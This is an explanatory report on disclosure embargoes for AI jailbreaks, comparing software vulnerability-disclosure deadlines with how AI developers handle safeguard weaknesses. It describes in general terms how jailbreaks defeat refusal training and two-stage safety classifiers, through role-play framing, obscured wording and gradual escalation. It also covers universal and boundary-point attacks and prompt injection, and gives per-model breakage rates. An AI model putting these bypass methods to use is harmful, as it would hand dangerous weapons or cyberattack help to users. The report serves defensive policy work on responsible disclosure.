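# Disclosure embargoes for AI jailbreaks and safeguard weaknesses

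## What an AI safeguard weakness is, and what a disclosure embargo does

A disclosure embargo is a period in which the people who know of a flaw in a product agree not to publish it, to give whoever can repair it time to do so. Software companies and security researchers have used embargoes for decades. AI developers now face a related problem. They build their models to refuse help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm, but outsiders keep finding ways to get that help. Any flaw that lets a user get it is a safeguard weakness. The most familiar kind is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

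Someone who finds a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, faced that decision in October 2025. He had a jailbreak that drew step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon from a model made by xAI, the company now called SpaceXAI. He sent the company's safety address a report with screenshots, the worst of them redacted. An automated reply came back and nothing else, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, recount. (His co-author, Adam Gleave, runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.)

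His other options were poor. Posting the method on social media would have let anyone use it before the company could block it. Some developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but xAI's excluded problems with the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, but participants must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Even the email carried some risk, because probing a model for harmful answers breaches developers' usage policies. A company's safe harbour, its promise not to act against good-faith research, may not cover jailbreaks.

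### The layers of protection

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. It usually has several layers of protection. Anthropic named four for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026: safety training, classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. It fails when the model mistakes a dangerous request for an innocent one. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, describes in general terms the common ways users cause this mistake. They may present the request as role-play, obscure its wording, or approach the subject gradually over several harmless-looking exchanges.

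A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic has described a version with two stages. A probe that needs little computing power reads the main model's internal activations on all traffic, and when it flags an exchange, a stronger classifier examines both sides of the conversation. The two stages together add about 1% to computing costs. A weakness in a safety classifier is a harmful exchange that it passes as benign. In the two-stage design, this can happen at either stage, because the stronger classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe flags.

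In monitoring, the developer searches records for signs of misuse after the event and shuts down what it finds. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives this as the reason the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. Monitoring fails when misuse fits no pattern the developer is looking for. Account controls, the remaining layer, restrict who may use what. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners, and a weakness at this layer would let somebody else get in. Such weaknesses are ordinary security flaws, which companies' existing programmes accept. The argument over disclosure is mostly about the first two layers, because Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from those programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

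Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unblock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) grades jailbreaks by how far past this margin they reach. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within the margin. A narrow harmful one unblocks only a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal one works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker who needs help with many steps can keep using it.

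How broadly a jailbreak must work to count as wide in scope is partly a convention. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft rating scale for cyber jailbreaks in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that a technique gets the top score for scope if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack. People can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have broken it by prompting, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

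An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, comes without most of these layers. The download includes the refusal training, but classifiers, monitoring and account controls exist only if whoever hosts the copy adds them. Zico Kolter of the safety company Gray Swan says in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that a firm running such a model itself wants to know that it behaves reasonably by default. The same article reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones in Gray Swan's tests. However, its starkest figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and that is a different failure from a jailbreak. Because the developer cannot withdraw or update every copy, an embargo on a flaw in an open-weight model may end with many copies still unrepaired.

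### An embargo, step by step

In software, the process around an embargo is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). A finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and the parties agree when to tell the public. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a coordinator since 1988, passing reports between finders and all affected vendors. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* assigns tasks to a finder, a reporter, a vendor, a coordinator and a deployer, who installs the fix. For a jailbreak, the sequence is finding, reporting, acknowledgement, reproduction, repair and publication.

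When a researcher finds a weakness, they may earn credit or money for it, but they also face legal risk for having looked for it. The developer does not yet know about the weakness. Users and the wider public are already at risk, because anyone else who finds the same prompt can use it.

The report has to contain the working prompt, or something close to it, for the developer to act on it. The researcher gives up most of their leverage by sending it. The developer gets a chance to act before an incident, but also a written record of a danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that such a record might later help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives a company some reason not to reply. The embargo begins when the researcher sends the report. In the older software practice that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to restore, it lasted a few months, and the person who found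 the flaw could still warn other affected parties in private.

Acknowledging a report takes a developer little effort, though it makes later inaction harder to excuse. It matters a lot to the researcher, who otherwise can't tell whether the developer is slow to fix the weakness or hasn't read the report. The public stays exposed in both cases. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI never got past the acknowledgement step.

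Next the developer tries to reproduce the result and decides how serious it is. This decision can raise or lower the finding's standing, even though the company is judging evidence against its own product. Reproduction is also less clear-cut than in software. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states, so a report has to meet some statistical standard. An attack that works once in a hundred tries is a different finding from one that works ninety times. An outside party can help with reproduction. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes a new class of attack that was reported to two AI companies, both of which replicated it in partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

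Developers usually fix a safeguard weakness by changing a classifier, at least at first. In June 2026 Anthropic learned of a method that Amazon researchers had used to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the method in over 99% of cases. The change protects the public, but the classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Under CERT/CC's scheme, the person who reported a flaw is responsible for confirming the fix, which someone who finds a jailbreak can do only if the developer leaves their account open.

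Publication then credits the researcher and lets everyone else see what happened and how long the company took. Other developers learn to check their own models. The company risks embarrassment, and the public is at risk because somebody could use the description to build a variant. If the parties agreed on a fixed deadline, the researcher publishes on that date whether or not a fix exists.

### Five levels of published detail

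Parties who agree that something should come out may still disagree about how much. What a finder can publish falls into five levels:

1. That a weakness exists.
2. Its severity and the products it affects.
3. The general class of technique.
4. The working prompt.
5. The harmful output.

The danger rises unevenly down this list. A working prompt loses much of its value to an attacker once the developer blocks it, unless it also works on another company's model. A harmful output, such as a workable weapon design, stays dangerous even after every developer has fixed every model. A completed fix can therefore be a reason to release the prompt, but never the output.

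Researchers already choose among the levels, and their arrangements for warning developers vary widely. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) names the models that failed and reports how badly, but redacts operational details. The developers received the unredacted version before publication, and government bodies, safety institutes and established security researchers can request it. The boundary-point paper goes to the third level. It describes a class of attack but omits significant parts of the algorithm and withholds the attack strings and the code. The companies received at least six weeks' notice. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards wear down over long conversations, names the kinds of framing that worked but withholds the prompts. Its author notified no vendor, reasoning that those framings were already widely known. Details can therefore be withheld from the public permanently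 without any embargo, as these prompts were.

Many disputes about secrecy concern the first three levels. OpenAI's bounty terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, put all prompts, completions, findings and communications under NDA, and Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without express consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential by contract, but they want researchers to be free to describe their work at a high level once a fix is in place or a set period has passed, and free to inform governments and other affected developers.

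The level of disclosure chosen can also change a weakness's severity rating. The scale that Anthropic drafted with industry partners has four components, one of which is discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score on that component, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is reasonable because a secret method is harder to misuse. But the rating then depends partly on whether the finder keeps the method secret, and a low discoverability score holds only as long as nobody else finds it.

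### Where the comparison with software becomes uncertain

A software company normally issues a patch and waits for its customers to install it. CERT/CC's sequence puts public awareness before deployment because deployers read the advisory and then apply the fix. The *CERT Guide to CVD* warns that knowledge of a flaw can favour attackers if deployers cannot fix it. The developer of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once, without users having to read an advisory. This removes one of the older reasons for publishing and may shorten the time for which an embargo is useful. Other developers still need to be warned, however, and outside checking becomes harder. Cattell and colleagues note that users of a hosted system cannot easily see which version they have, and that nobody outside can reproduce the problem after a fix. The fix may also be temporary. Anthropic later loosened Fable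 5's biology classifier so that it would stop fewer benign requests, and a similar adjustment elsewhere could in principle reopen a gap.

A fix may also be partial. The 99% figure for Fable 5 covers the specific technique in Amazon's report, and a reworded version might succeed more often. Anthropic says software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Waiting for a complete fix may delay publication indefinitely, but publishing after a partial fix may show readers where to look for remaining weaknesses.

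Others may also find the same weakness through ordinary trial and error. FAR.AI tested four leading models with combinations of common jailbreaks, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Newer models vary as well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of breaking chemical-weapons safeguards within one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both measured in November 2026. Keeping one prompt secret does little to stop a determined attacker if cheap, familiar methods already break the model, so an embargo is more useful for models that resist those methods, where working jailbreaks are scarce.

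## Fixed-deadline disclosure in software security

Fixed deadlines grew out of a disagreement between software vendors and security researchers. Vendors wanted researchers to keep a flaw secret until a fix was ready, because an earlier announcement would help attackers. Many researchers found that vendors were slow to fix flaws when they expected no announcement, so some published all the details immediately, a practice called full disclosure. CERT/CC writes in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that people who find flaws often feel that going public is the only way to make a vendor act.

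In 2000, CERT/CC offered a compromise that set a date for publishing flaws but limited the detail. Hernan (2000) announced in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, posted to the security researchers' mailing list Bugtraq, that from 9 October CERT/CC would publish the flaws it received 45 days after the report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC continued to withhold exploits, the programs that show how to attack a flaw. Exploits are the closest software equivalent of a working jailbreak prompt.

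Google's researchers adopted deadlines later. Before Google formed Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, they had let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). The team set a 90-day limit, which became the best-known deadline in the field.

### CERT/CC's 45 days

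The wording of CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure rule has barely changed since 2000. The 45 days give vendors time to write a fix, and the fixed date presses them to use that time. CERT/CC argues that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation and that a shorter limit wouldn't help. It tells vendors that the period starts with its first attempt to contact them, so they can't extend it by not answering.

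CERT/CC can shorten or extend the period. It will probably publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or if the threat is especially serious. It allows more time when the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Vendors can negotiate, but CERT/CC makes the final decision based on what it considers best for the community as a whole. It may also decline to publish. If a vendor disputes the assessment, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement beside its own.

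During the embargo, CERT/CC shares the report with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution. That often includes vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable, and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure. By default, Project Zero refuses to give its reports to third parties and asks vendors not to pass them on unnecessarily, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arguments about who belongs in the group. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models raises the same difficulty, because each additional developer who receives the report can protect more users but could also leak the prompt.

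### Project Zero's 90 days, and the 30 that followed

Project Zero has changed its disclosure rule several times. In 2020 it published every flaw on day 90, regardless of when the fix arrived. Vendors had to write the patch and get users to install it within those 90 days, and Project Zero hoped they would finish patches sooner to leave more time for installation. Willis (2021), writing for the team, reported that this had not happened significantly. Vendors also complained that details came out before most users had the update.

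From 2021, Project Zero set separate periods for writing a fix and installing it. A vendor had 90 days to write the fix. If it met that deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. It published immediately if the vendor missed the deadline. Willis admitted that this was a small step back from rapid publication, and he expected to shorten both periods, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022. Instead, the 90+30 rule lasted until November 2026.

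Two entries in Project Zero's public ledger show how the rule worked. On 27 February 2026, the team reported a flaw in Apple's system libraries, which gave Apple 90 days, until 28 May, to fix it. Apple fixed it on 11 May, day 73, so the details were due to be published 30 days later, on 10 June. On 17 March, the team reported a flaw in Pixel, Google's own phone. Google had not fixed it when the 90 days ended on 15 June, so the details were due to be published that day. The ledger still listed the flaw as unfixed on 3 November, 141 days after the deadline.

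Project Zero's *90+30 policy* also allowed a 14-day grace period if the vendor asked for it and expected to deliver a fix by day 104. Publication then moved to day 120. Project Zero reported another Pixel flaw on 13 March 2026, and Google fixed it on 16 June, day 95. A grace period would move publication of the details from 11 June, five days before the fix, to 11 July.

For flaws already under attack, Project Zero set a deadline of seven days instead of 90. The shorter deadline is meant to warn people because, as Google explains in its policy, more devices or accounts are compromised each day such a flaw stays secret and unpatched. Google concedes that seven days is aggressive. Under the 90+30 rule, a vendor could ask for three more days, and if it patched in time, Project Zero waited 30 days before publishing technical details.

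Project Zero has seldom made exceptions to its deadline. In 2025 it counted 10 extensions in 2,103 cases, including one for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws that it held for 216 days. If a vendor says that a report is invalid or that it won't issue a patch, Project Zero makes the report public, reasoning that an issue the vendor doesn't consider a security flaw needs no embargo. This gives vendors a reason to assess reports carefully. The same rule would have a large effect on jailbreaks, since several AI developers don't treat them as security flaws.

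Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that its reports usually describe one flaw, while a real attack on a modern device needs several that work together, plus much more engineering. It argues that attackers who can do that work could generally find another flaw anyway. The team also says that a patch tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. It accepts that the argument is weaker for design flaws that take little work to exploit. A working jailbreak prompt is closer to that exception, because a user can often paste it in and get an answer. The defence therefore supports publishing a general description of an unfixed jailbreak much more strongly than publishing the prompt.

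### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement, which Willis calls "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers," names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline. Project Zero withholds all technical detail until publication.

The trial was meant to solve a problem in supply chains. A chip maker may fix a flaw in its driver, but phone users stay exposed until the phone maker adds the new driver to an update. Willis calls this delay the upstream patch gap. Phone makers who know that a report exists can ask the chip maker about it and prepare. Willis acknowledges that the announcement may bring only unwelcome attention to vendors with no such chain, but the team preferred one rule for everyone.

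Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, welcomed the added pressure on vendors but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google gains when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. The ledger contains many flaws in Google's own products, which partly answers this objection, but it can't show how the team chooses its targets.

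A similar notice about a jailbreak would be of little use to an attacker, since people already assume that most models have some jailbreak, but it would be valuable to the finder. If a neutral body had run such a ledger in October 2025, the public could have seen within a week that xAI had received Barton-Cooper's report, and could have tracked how much time had passed since then.

### The shorter deadlines of November 2026

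On 13 November 2026 Project Zero abandoned the 90+30 rule. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team will publish each flaw a set number of days after reporting it, with no extra time for installation. The number is 90 for now. It falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Applying these rules to the Apple and Pixel flaws shows how much the change could matter:

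| Rule | Apple flaw, reported 27 February and fixed 11 May 2026 | Pixel flaw, reported 17 March 2026 and unfixed on 3 November |
|---|---|---|
| 90+30 (2021 to November 2026) | 10 June, 30 days after the fix | 15 June |
| 90 days | 28 May, 17 days after the fix | 15 June |
| 60 days | 28 April, 13 days before the fix | 16 May |
| 30 days | 29 March, 43 days before the fix | 16 April |

Only the 90+30 rule applied to these two reports, and Apple might have worked faster under a shorter deadline. The main purpose of the new schedule is to get vendors to work faster.

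Silvanovich's reasons are that language models help attackers find flaws, make it more likely that several people find the same one, and help attackers work out from a patch what it repairs. Attackers can now do the last of these so quickly that she suggests treating the time it takes as zero. In that case the 30 days conceal nothing, because attackers can already learn the flaw from the patch. This last reason applies less well to hosted AI models, because attackers receive no patch to study and can see only that a prompt has stopped working.

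The third reason is workload. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate over each one. Under the old rule, the fix started the 30 days, so Project Zero had to agree with the vendor on whether a flaw was fixed, which could take several rounds of messages. It will still record whether a fix exists, but this no longer affects the disclosure date. This may be the most useful part of the change for jailbreaks. Their fixes can be partial, so a rule that depends on agreement about the fix would lead to long disputes. Counting from the report avoids these disputes but sometimes means publishing before the weakness is closed.

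Severity doesn't affect the date either. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity changes how much harm it can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. However, Project Zero reports only flaws with a substantial security impact, so the rule never applies to trivial ones. Public reporting of jailbreaks isn't limited in this way.

A few exceptions remain. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting fall under Google's seven-day rule. The team may publish early if others have already revealed the details, and a vendor may ask for early publication. In rare cases, hardware flaws may still get more time.

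Vendors raised three objections when Project Zero consulted them. The first was that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. The second was that vendors might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones that had no deadline, and the third was that vendors who could not meet the new limit might stop trying. The team partly accepted the first objection and phased the change in over more than a year. The other two apply to any deadline that only some finders impose, including one for jailbreaks.

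### International standards and the Cyber Resilience Act

CERT/CC and Project Zero set these deadlines for themselves, and no international standard requires them. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission describe what a vendor should do with a report. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders. The vendor should provide a way to receive reports, communicate with the people who send them, and publish advisories that list the affected products and explain what users should do. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, where the vendor should verify the report, decide how urgent it is, develop, test and release a remedy, and watch for problems afterwards.

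Neither standard sets a universal deadline for a fix or for publication, so both can be followed by a processor maker that may need months for a repair and a website operator that may need only an afternoon. But this also means a finder can't cite either standard to show that a vendor has missed a deadline. A finder does have grounds for complaint if the vendor's only response is an automated message, as xAI's was to Barton-Cooper, because ISO/IEC 29147 calls for an exchange between vendor and finder.

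The legal time limits in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act apply to reports to authorities. These reporting duties begin in September 2026, 21 months after the Act entered into force in December 2024. The Act also requires manufacturers of digital products to adopt and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, according to the *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies. That requirement applies in full from December 2027.

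Under the Act as adopted, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning to the responsible national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It has 72 hours to send a fuller notification and, once a fix or other remedy is available, 14 days to send a final report. The reports are meant to help authorities learn of attacks early and coordinate a response. Authorities can know about a flaw for weeks without the public knowing.

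The Act's deadline also starts only when the manufacturer learns that a flaw has been exploited. A researcher's private report doesn't trigger it if nobody is known to have exploited the flaw, so the Act doesn't replace the researcher's own deadline. It is also uncertain how far the Act covers jailbreaks, because its drafters had in mind products such as routers, phones and software, and many people use AI models only through a website.

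### Bug bounties and open reporting channels

A company can open a channel for anyone to report flaws, and it can also pay for reports through a bug bounty. The company publishes a scope listing the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. Researchers who stay within the scope can expect payment and usually some legal protection, but the company decides whether a report qualifies and how much to pay for it.

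The terms of one bug bounty programme on HackerOne reward speed. The company pays only for the first report of a flaw, if it can reproduce the flaw in full, and pays once for several flaws that share a cause. Duplicate reports, which earn nothing under these terms, are becoming common. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, as researchers turn to AI tools.

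Permission to publish is a separate term that varies widely between programmes. Google has always let its finders publish after reasonable notice. For reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, Google will publish the report itself, no sooner than 30 days after the fix. The finder can stay anonymous and propose edits before publication. AI companies' jailbreak bounties are generally much stricter, since participants sign NDAs.

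Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative uses payment in a different way. It buys flaws in other companies' products from researchers, reports them to the vendors and sets the vendors a deadline. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) gives the standard limit as 120 days. A vendor that never responds may see an advisory 15 business days after the first attempt at contact. In 2022 the programme added shorter limits for flaws that an earlier patch had failed to fix:

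- 30 days for critical flaws that attackers are likely to exploit;
- 60 days for critical and high-severity flaws where the old patch gives some protection;
- 90 days for less serious flaws.

The programme's staff had noticed that they were paying for the same flaw more than once because vendors' patches didn't work. The shorter limits put pressure on vendors to fix flaws properly the first time.

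Who pays the researcher matters because a vendor can make silence a condition of payment. The Zero Day Initiative pays researchers itself and holds the vendor to a disclosure deadline, so researchers can be paid and still see the flaw published. A similar buyer could in principle exist for jailbreaks, though it would have to store a collection of dangerous prompts securely.

Anyone can send a report through an open channel without applying or being accepted, but usually with no promise of payment. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* provides an open channel for security flaws, but excludes adversarial testing of the company's models and problems with their outputs. It directs people with jailbreaks to a separate safety address and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. A finder who uses such an address keeps more freedom than a participant in an AI company's bounty, but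 has less assurance of payment, legal protection or even a reply.

### The AI laboratories' deadlines for other people's software

AI developers now find flaws in other people's software on a large scale, so they too have had to decide how long to wait before publishing details. Anthropic adopted the customary 90 days. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), its policy, says a maintainer (a person or group that looks after an open-source project) can get 14 more days if a fix is close. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer. It also tries to agree on a pace with the maintainer before sending many reports.

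On 16 November 2026, three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic cut these periods to 30 and 45 days (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The periods start on the day Anthropic reports to the vendor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* lists the other changes.

| Period | Reported before 1 January 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
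|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Deadline for flaws under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Silence before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait after a patch before full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic keeps separate periods for writing a fix and installing it, while Project Zero is dropping that separation. Anthropic also sets a shorter deadline for worse flaws, which Project Zero refuses to do. Both positions are defensible. Project Zero is right that a flaw's severity doesn't predict how soon an attacker will find it. But attackers can do more harm with a severe flaw while it is unpatched, which is a reason to hurry the vendor. Anthropic makes allowances for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require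 a change to a specification.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline. The company reports bugs privately and usually publishes only when the vendor or maintainer agrees. It reserves the right to publish without consent in several situations, including when there is credible evidence of attacks, when the vendor can't be reached, and when the vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix well. Seventeen months later, Anthropic responded to the growth in AI-found bugs by giving vendors less time.

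The exceptions in OpenAI's policy would let it publish in most of the cases a deadline is meant to address. But vendors don't know when OpenAI will publish, so the policy puts less pressure on them than a fixed deadline would. It is also easier on volunteers who maintain free software.

These policies apply only to flaws that the two companies report to others. Anthropic will soon give other companies 30 days to fix a serious flaw, while participants in its own jailbreak bounty need its express consent to publish, even after a fix. The cases differ in that a jailbreak prompt may be dangerous in ways that an ordinary bug report isn't. Still, for flaws it reports to others, Anthropic accepts that whoever is responsible for the fix should not control when the flaw is published.

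### How AI-found bugs strain the system

Many maintainers now receive more reports than they can handle. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) showed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 open-source projects on 2 November 2026. Maintainers had patched 629 of them, about one in eight, as far as the company knew. This proportion understates the maintainers' work, because many reports were recent and more than 3,000 had been sent without an outside firm checking them, so some may be false alarms. Even so, a deadline designed for an occasional report has a different effect on a project that receives dozens. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has given maintainers 30 more days on high- and critical-severity flaws that had already passed its 90-day limit.

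The dashboard also includes a ledger that lets Anthropic prove later that it knew about a flaw before disclosing it. For each flaw, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters that it computes from the details and that nobody can turn back into them. Once the company releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. After reporting a flaw, the company adds a severity rating to the ledger but withholds the project's name until the disclosure period ends. Project Zero's early notices instead name the product and omit the severity. A researcher could likewise publish a hash of a jailbreak prompt, keep the prompt secret, and later prove when they had it.

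Some security specialists doubt that shorter deadlines will help. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, warned that software maintainers are eventually "just going to burn out and give up". Anthropic says it will keep sending guidance with each report, and a patch or mitigation where possible. That reduces the work of writing a fix, but maintainers still have to test and release it.

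Maintainers also find it harder to keep secrets. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) describes coordinating reports for large open-source projects under a 90-day maximum embargo. The volume of private reports was causing accidents that broke embargoes early, and developers were pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to get help with them. Stanley considered making reports public on arrival for flaws that others were probably finding with the same tools, since this would let a whole community share the work.

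Colleagues gave Stanley reasons to keep the embargo. Some AI providers promise in their commercial contracts not to learn from customers' data. New data took around six months to reach a model, longer than the embargo. Finding a flaw with these services also still took time and money, so someone else would not necessarily find the same one. Stanley decided for the moment to continue discouraging unnecessary embargoes and to warn colleagues about using public AI services on secret reports.

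Open-source distributors use much shorter embargoes. The companies and volunteers who package Linux for users share unpublished flaws on a private mailing list, which has long capped embargoes at 14 days. A fix often exists or is close by the time a flaw reaches the list, and the delay is meant to let all the distributors test and release it together. The cap is short because many people on the list know about the flaw before it is published.

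Even a much shorter embargo can fail. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days. Other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft's security team confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

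## The case for an embargo followed by publication

Those who want to adapt the software model to AI would warn developers privately, give them time to act, and then tell the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave made a detailed case for this in August 2026. They argue that finders must choose between an NDA that can silence them indefinitely and a public post on X, and that many choose the post. A time-limited embargo would avoid both permanent silence and early exposure.

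The case for an embargo depends on developers being able to use the time to fix the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it. Google has rejected disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If Google is right, an embargo would either last a very long time or end with the weakness unfixed.

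Supporters of embargoes also worry about what finders do when no disclosure channel suits them. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on a black market. Others may publish out of frustration, as an independent researcher recently did with six Microsoft flaws. The evidence that jailbreakers behave the same way is weaker, consisting mostly of critical comments on the forum Hacker News about an OpenAI biology bounty. One user wrote that signing an NDA in this area "is a lot to ask".

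Supporters can also point to how Anthropic handles flaws in other companies' software. The company shortened its disclosure deadlines because it no longer expects a reported flaw to stay private for months, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). A developer that believes this about software flaws needs a separate reason to expect a jailbreak to stay secret indefinitely.

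### Four changes developers could make now

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for four changes that need no new institution. One is the narrower NDA, which would cover only full prompts and harmful outputs. It would expire after a set period, so the developer would have a deadline and could not keep the researcher silent by never fixing the weakness. It would also let researchers warn other developers whose models are vulnerable to the same jailbreak, which current NDAs may not allow.

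Anthropic has already loosened an NDA in this way for its partners in Project Glasswing, who use its Mythos model to find software flaws (American Banker, *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*). JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, can now formally share findings with community and regional banks that run the same software. A similar exception for jailbreaks would need tighter limits on who receives the warning, since the warning might include a prompt that still works on a rival's model.

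Another change is a public severity rubric, detailed enough for an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity to judge whether a finding qualifies. If the developer did the grading, an independent expert would ideally hear appeals. The developer could override the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would publish the total number of overrides. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale provides part of such a rubric, but only for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

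Barton-Cooper and Gleave want reporting channels to stay open all year and to cover many kinds of harm. Some existing bounties run for only a month or two and cover one product or one type of attack. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that the bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in occasional private campaigns. Google's users can mark an answer as unsafe, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no place for them to describe the method that produced it.

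They go too far when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report a CBRN jailbreak safely. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form, open since at least March, where anyone can submit a universal jailbreak that draws out information about biological threats. But the page gives no terms on publication, payment or legal protection, so finders can't learn from it what they may say afterwards.

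The remaining change is regular sharing between companies. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, exchange information about jailbreaks and fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like members to use it heavily and publish how much they use it. Outsiders currently can't tell whether a report to one member reaches the others.

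### The clearinghouse

In the medium term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third-party clearinghouse to take over much of this work. It would start by accepting reports about released models year-round from users and outside researchers. It would verify submitters' identities and have them sign the narrower NDA. The identity check would help it pay people and enforce the contract, but might deter finders who fear legal action and would rather stay anonymous.

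The clearinghouse would then grade each report against one standard, written with input from all the leading developers. Today, one company may treat a finding as severe while another shows little interest in it. Outside specialists would check outputs that seemed to meet the standard. For example, a biologist could say whether a model's instructions would work, which a jailbreaker may be unable to judge.

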